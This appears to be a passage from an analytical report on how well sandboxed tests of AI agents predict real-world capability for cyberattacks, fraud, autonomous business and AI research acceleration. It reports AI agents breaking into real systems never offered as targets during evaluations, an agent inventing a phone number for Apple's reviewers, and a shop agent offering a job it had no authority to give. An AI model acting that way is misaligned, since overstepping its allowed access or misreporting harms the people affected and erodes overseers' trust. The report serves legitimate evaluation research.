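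*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) is the best-known comparison on a live network. The Stanford-led team had ten professionals and several AI agents look for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines. The team's own agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall. It found nine real weaknesses, and 82% of its reports were valid. Agents raised more false alarms than the professionals and struggled with tasks that required a graphical interface.

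The Stanford comparison shows that late-2025 agents could do useful attack work on a large, untidy network not built for testing. It is weaker evidence that they could get past a security team, because the university had agreed to the test and its IT staff knew about it, so they did not respond as they would to a criminal. Participants also scored points for finding weaknesses, while a real attacker would then have to use them to steal or damage something without being stopped.

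### Break-ins at real organisations

Real incidents lack the simplifications of a test. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Australian government systems, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed public and non-public files. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), the agent reached four government systems and got in through a public reporting interface, without an account or password. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs, and told the government on September 10, 84 days after the breach.

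The breach shows that an agent can get into a real government system that its owners never offered as a target. The long delay also suggests that the agency's monitoring missed the intrusion or did not recognise it. But the agent attacked through a public page and may not have met a strong defence, so the breach doesn't show that it could have defeated one.

Other incidents have the same limitation. *BlueSTAR* summarises a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which models under evaluation carried out thousands of actions from start to finish. It also describes a spying campaign, reported by Anthropic in November 2025, in which an AI system did 80% to 90% of the work against about 30 targets, but that figure doesn't measure how often the attacks succeeded.

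*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer. AISI also had an incident in July. Most of the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. These cases show that agents will find basic security weaknesses, which is enough for many threat models because plenty of organisations have them.

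Criminals seem to be using agents in much the same way. In September, Martin reported that cyberattacks had not risen noticeably. By November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The agency said that none of the exploited weaknesses were new and that the tools gave the typical attacker no new capability. It attributed the change to greater speed, scale and persistence at lower cost. An assessment that considered only whether agents can defeat the best defences would miss this harm.

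Reported incidents can't give a success rate, because nobody counts the attempts. If an agent tries 500 companies and gets into five, the public may hear about three of those and none of the 495 that kept it out. Intruders who were never noticed are also missing, and they may be the most capable ones. A lack of reported break-ins at well-defended organisations is therefore weak evidence that agents can't get in, while one confirmed case would show that they can.

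## Work inside live companies and with real people

A fraudster usually has to get someone to believe an email and approve a payment, while an intruder can sometimes break into a computer system without dealing with anyone who works there. Evaluators can copy a company's software and files into a container, but they have to replace its staff and customers with scripts or language models. A few tests in real organisations give some idea of how much this substitution matters.

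### What a container cannot copy

Employees know many things that nobody has written down, such as which manager really approves invoices, which customer always pays late and which warnings they can ignore. Test authors avoid depending on this knowledge by putting everything the agent needs in the instructions. For this reason, METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or an outside contractor. An agent with an eight-hour time horizon can't necessarily do what someone who knows the project well can do in eight hours.

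Real people also answer late, misunderstand, refuse and lie. Some actions need approval from a person who may be away. When a reply can take a week, the agent has to remember what it asked for and notice if no reply comes. Colleagues share budgets and machines, and they will complain if an agent uses too much of either. An agent that pays the wrong account has to deal with the consequences.

Real people don't always make a task harder. A tired clerk may pay a false invoice that a suspicious language model would have questioned. How much the difference matters depends on the threat:

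| Threat | What it needs from real people | Possible stand-in in a container |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud | Staff who believe a message and approve a payment | A language model that plays the clerk |
| Getting a job under a false identity | Managers and colleagues who stay convinced for months | Written interview questions |
| Buying restricted materials | A supplier that checks its customers | A made-up web shop |
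| An agent that earns its own money | Customers, suppliers and a bank | A simulated market |
| Hiding a flaw in widely used software | Maintainers who accept the change | Automatic tests |
| AI research without human help | Sound decisions about which results to trust | Short tasks with a scoring script |

### An app that had to pass Apple's review

CRUX, a project by 17 researchers, tests agents on long tasks in real settings. In its first experiment, published in April 2026, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build an iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They chose a simple breathing app because they were less interested in the code than in the steps around it, such as signing the app, publishing a privacy policy and satisfying Apple's reviewers.

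The agent was Claude Opus 4.6, running in a general-purpose agent program called OpenClaw. The researchers gave it a virtual Mac, an email account, a GitHub account for storing code and an Apple developer account. Setting this up took them about eight hours and $50. They did two dry runs that did not involve Apple's review system. Apple's rules required a person to create the developer account and approve the final release.

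In the real run, the agent wrote the app, published the privacy policy, filled out Apple's forms and submitted everything within 45 minutes. Apple took ten days to approve it. The agent needed one avoidable human intervention because it could not find login details the researchers had already given it. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for the real one, and Apple approved the app anyway. The published app has a sound switch that doesn't work.

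A container version would probably not have shown why the phone number mattered, because a script could check that the agent had filled in the field but not whether a reviewer would call.

The wait also accounts for nearly all of the roughly $1,000 cost, since developing and submitting the app cost only about $25. The researchers set the agent to check the app's status every five minutes, or about 2,900 times over ten days, at 34 cents per check. At that price, hourly checks would have cost about $80. An assessor should not treat $1,000 as the price of getting an app through review.

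Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple four weeks before publishing, because spammers might soon use agents to submit thousands of apps. The experiment shows that one simple app can get through with very little help, and a spammer would have to do most of the set-up only once. It doesn't show whether thousands of apps would get through, since Apple's staff might notice the pattern, close the accounts or demand more proof of identity.

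### A shop with real customers

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI, put an agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had to manage the stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. In the first phase it ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. The Decoder reports that it found suppliers for unusual requests, such as Dutch specialty foods, but lost money by selling below cost and handing out discounts.

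Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop did better in a second phase. Claudius ran on newer models, first Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. It had a customer database, a browser for comparing prices, and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. The business expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare. According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was simply requiring the agent to look up prices and delivery dates before quoting them. But Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during the same months, and its employees grew tired of pressing for discounts. The profits therefore don't show how much better the newer models were at running a shop.

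Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, to set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Both agents used the same model and had many of the same blind spots. A container test has the same weakness if one model plays both the worker and the manager who approves its work.

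Most of the remaining failures began with a person who wanted something. One engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to agree until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, though it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was below California's minimum. Another employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the chief executive, and Claudius ended up announcing that a member of staff had been elected to run the business. Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system, and the reporters got the agent to give away all its products, according to Kapoor and colleagues.

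These results are most relevant to threat models in which an agent has to earn money among people who try to cheat it. They are much less relevant to invoice fraud, where the agent would do the cheating. People also stocked the shelves and made the purchases, so an agent without human helpers would have had a harder job. But the customers were unusually difficult, because they were colleagues who spent months trying to trick the shopkeeper for fun, and an ordinary shop might have been easier.

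In a third phase, begun by April 2026, Andon Labs gave a Claude-based agent called Luna a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco. Luna's job is to make a profit, and it chooses the products, designs the brand and hires human employees. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic’s vending machine became an AI café in just 12 months* describes a further step in which a lead agent directs others that handle purchasing, customers and deliveries. A bad decision in a shop with a lease and employees is much harder to undo than selling snacks too cheaply. The later shops could therefore test whether an agent can recover from its own mistakes, if Andon Labs publishes the losses and human interventions along with the successes.

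### Simulated companies

Andon Labs had already built a simulated vending business called Vending-Bench. According to IntuitionLabs, leading models made thousands of dollars in it on average, against a human baseline of $844, while the live shop lost money at first. The simulation may well have been too easy, but this comparison doesn't prove it, because the high earners included versions of Gemini and Grok, while the live shop started with Claude Sonnet 3.7. A fair test would run the same agent in the same shop, first with simulated customers and then with real ones.

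Other suites, such as OfficeTown, simulate whole workplaces. In TheAgentCompany, a made-up software firm, language models play the agent's colleagues. Unlike single-program tests, such tests can show whether an agent navigates several programs and asks for information it lacks.

A simulated colleague knows only what the test author wrote down or the model makes up. It has no other work to do and can't lose its job for approving a false invoice. Developers train language models to be helpful, and Anthropic suspects that this training caused many of its shop agents' bad decisions. A simulated clerk may therefore give in too easily, but one told to watch for fraud may be more suspicious than a real clerk.

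When an attack depends on persuading people, its success against a simulated clerk is weak evidence about whether it would work on real staff until someone compares the clerk's decisions with theirs. An agent's failure to get useful information from a cooperative simulated colleague is stronger evidence that it would also fail with real colleagues, because busy people would probably be less patient.

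### Code that passes its tests but fails review

Software projects offer a rare chance to compare an automatic score with the decision of the people who would use the work. On SWE-bench, an agent's fix to a project counts as a success if it passes the tests. Kapoor and colleagues report that the projects' maintainers would not accept most of the passing solutions. So if an agent passes 80% of the tasks, maintainers would accept its work on fewer than 40%. METR also found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

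Maintainers care about qualities that tests often leave out, such as whether other programmers can understand the code and safely change it. The same problem appears in much larger projects. Kapoor and colleagues describe an engineer who used Claude to rebuild Next.js, a popular tool for making websites, for about $1,100. According to the first announcement, the new version covered 94% of the original, but later analyses found lasting security problems.

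How far to discount a coding score depends on what the code is for. A criminal who needs a program to work once doesn't need a maintainer's approval, so automatic tests may be close to the real standard. Someone who wants to slip a hidden flaw into widely used software needs the maintainers to accept the change. A company that uses agents for its own research is in between, since its engineers can repair a promising but untidy solution. The discount should also allow for maintainers rejecting some code written by people.

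There may be a similar gap inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates how long a task OpenAI's and Google's models can complete 80% of the time, based on data about how each company's staff use AI. Horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the estimate from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's. An assessor shouldn't simply divide METR's horizons by 33, because Naam derived the benchmark figures from a general index of model scores, and company staff don't choose their tasks the way METR does. But the comparison is further evidence that horizons measured on tidy tasks overstate how long a task models can complete in everyday work.

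### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

Agents that can reliably complete only short tasks can still save researchers a lot of time when people choose the tasks and check the results. To measure the overall effect, METR examined research inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

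METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, staff numbers and the computing power used for training. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that they saw employee surveys and results for unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's own list of the material, which includes Anthropic's analyses of its speed-up and its forecasts for a future model.

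METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered this estimate very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

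When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The index comes from benchmarks, so even an assessment made inside a company has some sandboxability bias. A doubling in the pace of benchmark progress doesn't show that models are improving twice as fast at work that nobody can score automatically.

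METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If that guess is right, progress without AI's help would be running at about 1.2 times its old rate. METR had to infer AI's contribution from internal data because it couldn't compare Anthropic with an identical company working without AI.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a twofold acceleration requires researchers to work much more than twice as fast. Progress comes from both computing power and better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double. (This is correct if methods normally supply between half and two-thirds of progress.) Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra uses a factor of 2 to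 3. Finding better methods in turn takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important:

speed-up in methods = √(speed-up in labour × speed-up in experimental computing power)

If computing power doesn't speed up, labour has to speed up 4 to 9 times, the square of 2 to 3. Cotra raises this to about 10, because the easiest discoveries come first and later ones take more work. The result depends heavily on the assumption that labour and computing power are equally important. If labour counted for 70% and computing power for 30%, the range would fall to between 2.7 and 4.8.

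Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models make them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's result. But people are poor judges of their own speed-up. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

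Experiments can avoid some of these problems, but they are becoming harder to run on real work. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) describes an attempt to repeat an earlier METR study in which AI tools had made experienced programmers 20% slower. This time, more programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too small. Some participants ran several agents at once, so the researchers could not reliably measure the time spent on each task.

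METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gets around the refusals by giving everyone AI. It randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours of active work to make the same training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This is good evidence that the two models differ, but only on a single task with a clear measure of success.

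The resulting figures measure different things, so it would make no sense to average them:

| Measure | Factor | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark index | 1.9 | Anthropic's pace of improvement since October 2025 with its earlier pace |
| Merged code | 8 | Amount per engineer per day in spring 2026 with 2024 |
| Staff estimates | About 12 | Employees' productivity with and without internal models |
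| Randomised pilot | 1.8 | Time needed with Fable 5 and with Opus 4.6 on one task |

Outsiders can check only part of METR's case. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers. According to Cotra, the redactions included METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI, and Mowshowitz reports that they also included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR also notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. An assessor can therefore cite the twofold estimate as METR's judgment, but has no basis for a range narrower than 1.3 to 3.

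The width of that range matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold speed-up. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic crosses the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up below the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

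METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has now crossed the threshold. The public evidence is consistent with factors both above and below 2, so it can't settle the question.

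### When feedback is slow or unclear

Research also requires decisions that take months to prove right or wrong, such as which question to study next. Kinniment and colleagues at METR included some tasks of this kind in their November update. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

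A model can write a test design in a container, but a script can't measure how good the design is. Even an expert may not know until somebody has used it.

Two tasks are not enough to measure how far models trail experts in general. The weight of the first result also depends on how many designs METR's staff judged. If they had judged ten and found none useful, the true rate of useful designs could still be as high as 26%. The staff also design such tests for a living, so their standard was demanding.

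Weak judgment in AI models does not much hinder a company that uses them to speed up its own research, because experienced people can choose the questions and discard the bad ideas. That may be how Anthropic's research could accelerate so much while models still did badly on METR's judgment tasks. A model running a research programme alone would have to make those decisions itself, and its scores on tasks with quick, clear feedback would not reliably predict how well it would do.

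## Working out whether the assessment errs high or low

An audit shows where a test suite differs from the threat model, but not whether the differences make the agent look too capable or too weak. For a simplified task, the assessor can often work this out by comparing the tested version with the real one:

- If the tested version is easier than reality in every respect that matters, failure helps to rule the capability out, and success proves little.
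- If the tested version is harder than reality in some respect, failure proves little.

As in the error formula, q is the agent's pass rate on the simplified version of a task and p is the rate it would have on the real task. If the simplified version is easier in every respect, p can't be higher than q. So if q is near zero, p is too, but if q is 90%, p could be anywhere from 0 to 90%. If the simplified version is harder in every respect, p is at least as high as q, so success on it is strong evidence that the agent can do the real task. Many simplified tasks are easier in some respects and harder in others, and then neither a pass nor a failure is strong evidence about the real task.

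If a test is harder than the real task in even one respect, an agent's failure on it doesn't show that the agent would fail at the real task. A simulated network without employees is easier to attack because nobody raises the alarm, but it is also harder because the agent can't trick anyone into giving it a password. Vague instructions and short time limits also make a test harder, since a real attacker could give clearer instructions and more time.

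To apply the rule, the assessor lists the differences for each simplified task, with a particular attacker in mind. Here are the three simplified tasks from the invoice fraud example, with two versions of the last one:

| Simplified task | Easier than reality | Harder than reality | What a pass shows | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get into the supplier's mailbox, on a practice server | Nobody notices repeated attempts | No employee to trick | Little | Little |
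| Read the supplier's accounts, in a free program | More public examples to learn from | Nothing important | It can probably read similar programs | It probably can't read the real accounts |
| Answer the accounts staff, played by a model told to be helpful | The clerk replies at once and trusts the agent | Nothing important | Little | It probably couldn't convince real staff |
| Answer the accounts staff, played by a model told to look for fraud | The clerk replies at once | The clerk is more suspicious than most people | Some ability to persuade | Little |

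The two versions of the simulated clerk differ by one line in their instructions. Whether a failure counts depends on that line, so an assessor who sees only the scores can't apply the rule.

The rule doesn't apply to excluded tasks, because they have no result to interpret. For those, and for simplified tasks with differences in both directions, the assessor has to rely on more general arguments about containers. There are reasonable arguments that the assessment errs high and that it errs low.

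### The case that container tests overstate the danger

Test tasks are usually much tidier than real work. Kwa and colleagues at METR tried to measure this by listing 16 "messiness" factors that make real tasks harder and giving each task in their test suite one point for every factor it had. The factors include an environment that changes on its own and an outcome that a program can't fully score. The average task scored about 3 out of 16 and none scored above 8, so even the messier half of the suite was fairly tidy.

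Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that no model passed more than 30% of that messier half, and argues that METR should have made this its main result. The figure dates from March 2025, when the best model tested had a time horizon of about an hour, so it doesn't show how current models would do. If the messier tasks were also longer, that would explain part of the low score, but Kwa and colleagues controlled for length and still found that each extra messiness factor lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. By that estimate, the success rate on a real job with ten of the factors would be about 55 points lower than on the average task of the same length. That is a long extrapolation, because the suite contains no tasks with that many factors.

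Kwa and colleagues also found that models were improving about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half. If that still holds, models will develop a capability later on messy tasks than on tidy ones, but they will still develop it.

Witkin also objects to the human times that define the horizon. On problems from METR's own code, METR's engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the outside professionals METR hired to time the tasks. A "five-hour" task might therefore take an expert on the project less than an hour. This matters more if the threat is an agent that replaces a company's own researchers than if it is an intruder, who is usually unfamiliar with the victim's systems and would probably need about as long as METR's outsiders did.

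Most harmful plans also face opponents, such as a bank's fraud team. In a list that Witkin quotes, METR acknowledged that none of its tasks involved other autonomous agents and that very few punished a single mistake. Cyber ranges without defenders have the same weakness. Many victims do have poor defences, which is the usual reply, but this only helps if the threat model is about those victims.

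The argument from training is harder to rebut. Companies can train models on any kind of task that a program can grade. Thomas Kwa pointed out in a January 2026 note for METR that test designers who want to avoid overstating the models' abilities would therefore have to build more realistic tasks than the companies build for themselves. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that the faster progress it found since 2024 may not extend to work that is hard to verify.

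Some evidence suggests that models are improving at such work too. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues useful. But *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. The November update has only a few tasks of this kind, though.

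Test authors also choose tasks in a way that pushes scores down. Kwa writes that METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. Scores on a new suite therefore start low, and may then rise faster than ability in general, because the authors picked tasks that models were likely to be able to do next.

### What agents manage in everyday research

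Records of real use give a rough idea of the size of the gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents perform on research tasks from the company's staff. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company estimates that in October agents finished without human help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours.

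These two figures give a crude version of METR's curve. Doubling the task length lowered success from 46% to 35%. If the same trend holds for shorter tasks, agents at OpenAI succeed 50% of the time on tasks of a little over two hours and 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. Faisal reports that Naam's adjusted figure for OpenAI is also 16 minutes. Faisal also reports that the best models can now finish METR tasks that take a person about a working week. Even if that means a time horizon of 40 hours, it is only about 18 times the OpenAI figure at 50% success, well below the 33-fold gap Naam calculated at 80%. The models behind the two comparisons may differ, so neither ratio is exact, but an assessor can't correct every time horizon by the same factor.

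The type of work also matters a great deal. EconoTimes gives OpenAI's estimated success rate as 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Both are computing tasks inside one company, so an average over an entire threat model could hide much larger differences.

OpenAI's figures may themselves understate what agents can do. Staff may assign tasks that no agent could finish with the information it has, and Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his comparison. A run also counts as a failure if a person had to step in, even if only to give a one-line hint that a fraudster working with the agent would readily supply.

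Any correction based on these figures will soon be out of date. In the seven months after March, the success rate doubled from 23% on the two-to-four-hour tasks and nearly tripled from 13% on the longer ones.

### Time horizons in other kinds of work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time horizon metric to nine existing benchmarks. Horizons for software, science questions and mathematics contests were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes. In visual computer use, where an agent looks at a screen and clicks on things, they were 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa repeated that figure in his January note and attributed the gap partly to poor perception. He also estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

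The 40-to-100-fold gap was a rough estimate because METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, the main test of visual computer use, and had to assume how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. OSWorld's researchers had traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. A better clicking tool might have prevented many of those failures, so the low scores probably understated what the models could do.

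Nobody seems to have published a newer comparison across domains, but OSWorld 2.0 allows an informal update for computer use. A curve through Claude Opus 4.8's scores on the two OSWorld suites (83.5% on tasks of about two minutes and 20.6% on tasks of about 1.6 hours) crosses 50% at around 17 minutes. METR's 2025 ratios imply that the horizon was then 1 to 2.5 minutes, so agents have become much better at using computers. But the gap between computer use and METR's tasks may not have closed. If Opus 4.8 had a horizon of 16 hours on METR's tasks, the most that METR's older suite could measure reliably, its computer-use horizon would still be nearly 60 times shorter.

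A large gap in horizons between domains can mean a short delay if horizons double quickly. A factor of 50 is between five and six doublings. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, as Faisal reports it, a model in the lagging domain would reach today's leading horizon in about 20 months. METR's figures for Tesla's self-driving software show a doubling time of about 20 months, and at that pace reaching it would take more than nine years. An assessor who discounts a result because it comes from the wrong kind of task should therefore also estimate how long the discount will apply.

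AI systems can have much longer horizons on other tasks than on software. Epoch AI cites an analysis of chess by which computers of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days, though they were useless for nearly everything else. The untested tasks in a threat model might have long horizons, like chess, or short ones, like making coffee, and the horizon on software tasks doesn't show which.

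### The case that container tests understate the danger

Evaluators have to run each model on many tasks, so they can't spend much on any one. Some users spend far more. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. That would pay for about 137 attacks on the UK AI Security Institute's hardened range, at the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attacks there.

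More money doesn't always produce better results. METR reports that on its original suite, it gave models enough computing power for their performance to level off. But those tasks were short by current standards, and success on tasks of several weeks may well keep rising with the budget. Most criminals can't spend $23,000 a day, so this argument matters mainly for well-funded attackers.

Retries take fewer resources, and they help many more attackers. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish an agent's average performance from the best it can do under favourable conditions, and benchmarks measure the average. Suppose an agent succeeds in 10% of independent attempts at a task. An attacker who can try 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one success. If each failure also carries a 20% risk of getting the attacker caught, the chance falls to about 36%. The 10% score therefore seriously underestimates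 the chance of success for someone who emails thousands of strangers, but it is a better guide for an intruder who may get only one chance.

The same difference affects the time horizon, which uses a success rate of 50%. According to Epoch AI, raising the required rate to 80% cut the horizon of the best model of early 2025 from an hour to about 15 minutes. On the same curve, an attacker who needs to succeed only 20% of the time would get a horizon of about four hours. Kwa warns that METR's model doesn't fit the two ends of the curve separately, so these figures are less certain than the one at 50%. Kapoor and colleagues report that reliability is improving more slowly than average accuracy, which should reassure people who worry about long plans that allow no mistakes.

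Agents also fail for reasons that would hardly trouble a real attacker, such as a CAPTCHA or a missing program. Deciding which obstacles are incidental is difficult. A bank's identity check is meant to stop attackers, so treating it as incidental would overstate the threat. It helps to ask what an attacker would need to get past the obstacle. Paying someone to solve a CAPTCHA costs almost nothing, while getting a bank account in another person's name takes money and contacts and carries some risk of arrest.

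Finally, people can do what the agent can't, so Kapoor and colleagues let human operators step in during open-world evaluations. An attacker can also use human help, but accomplices make mistakes, want a share of the money and may talk to the police. Human help also takes more time than one would expect from a test score. Kwa points out that doubling a model's time horizon doesn't halve the human work it needs, because the model tends to fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix.

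### Whether to study novices or experts

The argument about human help is strongest in biology, where researchers disagree about which people to study. Laboratory trials have mostly recruited beginners, because they are easy to find and start from a similar level. Critics argue that AI will help skilled people first, because an expert knows what to ask, recognises a bad answer and may need help with only one or two steps. They expect people with some training to get dangerous help well before a trial finds that beginners can finish the work.

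The critics also cite past attacks. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees working on its weapons. US investigators concluded that a senior biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

Defenders of the novice studies argue that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose that one person in a million would commit mass murder if they could. A country of 300 million people would then have 300 potential attackers, but a group of 200,000 people with a doctorate in biology would have an expected 0.2. Novices would be the larger threat unless an expert were more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice.

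That ratio is less extreme than it sounds. If a beginner working without AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success and an expert has an even chance, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.03 from beginners and 0.1 from experts. If AI raises the beginner's chance to 1 in 1,000 and the expert's to 3 in 4, the expected number rises to 0.3 from beginners but only 0.15 from experts. These inputs are invented, and the historical cases suggest that experts may be over-represented among people who try. But the example shows how the main danger could shift from experts today to beginners after a few more model releases.

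Studying experts gives earlier warning, while studying beginners shows how many more people could become dangerous. For most biological threat models, the most informative group to study would be the people in between, such as graduates with a year or two of laboratory experience. They far outnumber specialists, and an AI model would have fewer missing skills to make up for than it would with beginners.

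People with different amounts of experience are hard to compare. One solution is to have each person do two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, and to vary the order. Each participant then serves as their own comparison.

The direction rule applies to human trials too. A trial of beginners is harder than reality for an attacker with trained staff, because the participants lack hands-on experience, so their failure proves little about that attacker. Even for a lone beginner, the main laboratory trial was harder than reality in one respect, because participants couldn't ask anyone for help on forums or by email. This restriction applied to the groups with and without AI, so it could have lowered both success rates without changing the difference between them much.

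### How wide the honest range is

When the general arguments point both ways, an assessor can still calculate the limits. Suppose coverage is 0.4 and the agent passes 80% of the tasks that evaluators tested as they are. If it would fail every other task, its pass rate over the whole threat model is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. If it would pass every other task, the rate is 0.32 + 0.6 = 0.92. Statisticians call these two figures worst-case bounds:

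lowest rate = c × r

highest rate = c × r + (1 − c)

Here c is coverage and r is the pass rate on the tasks tested without modification. The distance between the bounds is 1 − c, or 0.6 in this example, regardless of the number of runs.

If the evaluators have made few runs and know r only to within 0.1, the bounds are 0.28 and 0.96. Unlimited further runs would bring them back to 0.32 and 0.92, narrowing the range from 0.68 to 0.60. If the threat model has 100 tasks, testing ten of the missing ones would narrow it by a further 0.10.

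Published error bars cover only the smaller of these two uncertainties, and even they can be wide. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under 2 hours to over 20 hours. *How to game the METR plot* criticizes the 2025 part of METR's trend for depending on just 14 tasks of one to four hours.

The direction rule can narrow the range without any new tests. Suppose that 40 of the 100 tasks were tested as they are, 30 were simplified and 30 were excluded. The agent passed 32 of the 40 unchanged tasks and 18 of the 30 simplified ones. If every simplified version was easier than the real task, the assessor can count the 12 failures on them as real failures, and the upper bound falls from 0.92 to 0.80. If every simplified version was harder, the 18 passes count as real passes, and the lower bound rises from 0.32 to 0.50. In practice, some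 simplified versions will be easier and others harder, so the assessor should count only the failures on the easier ones and the passes on the harder ones.

An average over tasks is the wrong measure when an attack needs every step to succeed. Take a plan with four steps, two of them tested. The agent succeeds at one tested step 80% of the time and at the other 70% of the time, in each case given that everything before it has worked. (With rates that ignore the earlier steps, the product can come out too low, as it did in the laboratory trial.) The agent gets through both tested steps 56% of the time, and the chance of completing the whole plan depends on the other two:

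| Assumption about the two untested steps | Chance of completing the plan |
|---|---|
| None | 0 to 56% |
| Together they succeed 5% of the time | 2.8% |
| Each succeeds 75% of the time | 31.5% |
| A skilled person does each, with 90% success | 45% |

The test results are the same in every row, but whether they make the threat look too large or too small depends on who the attacker is and who is helping. An assessor who sees 56% and calls the plan likely to succeed has badly overrated a lone beginner who would fail at the laboratory work. Another assessor might decide that the laboratory steps are too hard and report a chance of under 5%, which would be about nine times too low for a group with a trained technician.

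How much a better model raises the threat also depends heavily on the attacker. If the model's successor passes both tested steps 95% of the time, the chance of success rises from 2.8% to 4.5% for the attacker who is stuck on the other two steps, and from 45% to 73% for the attacker with skilled help.

Working backwards from a decision can help. If a developer has promised stronger safeguards once the chance of success exceeds 10%, the two untested steps would together have to succeed more than 18% of the time to pass that threshold. The assessor can then ask people who know those steps the much narrower question of whether they would succeed that often.

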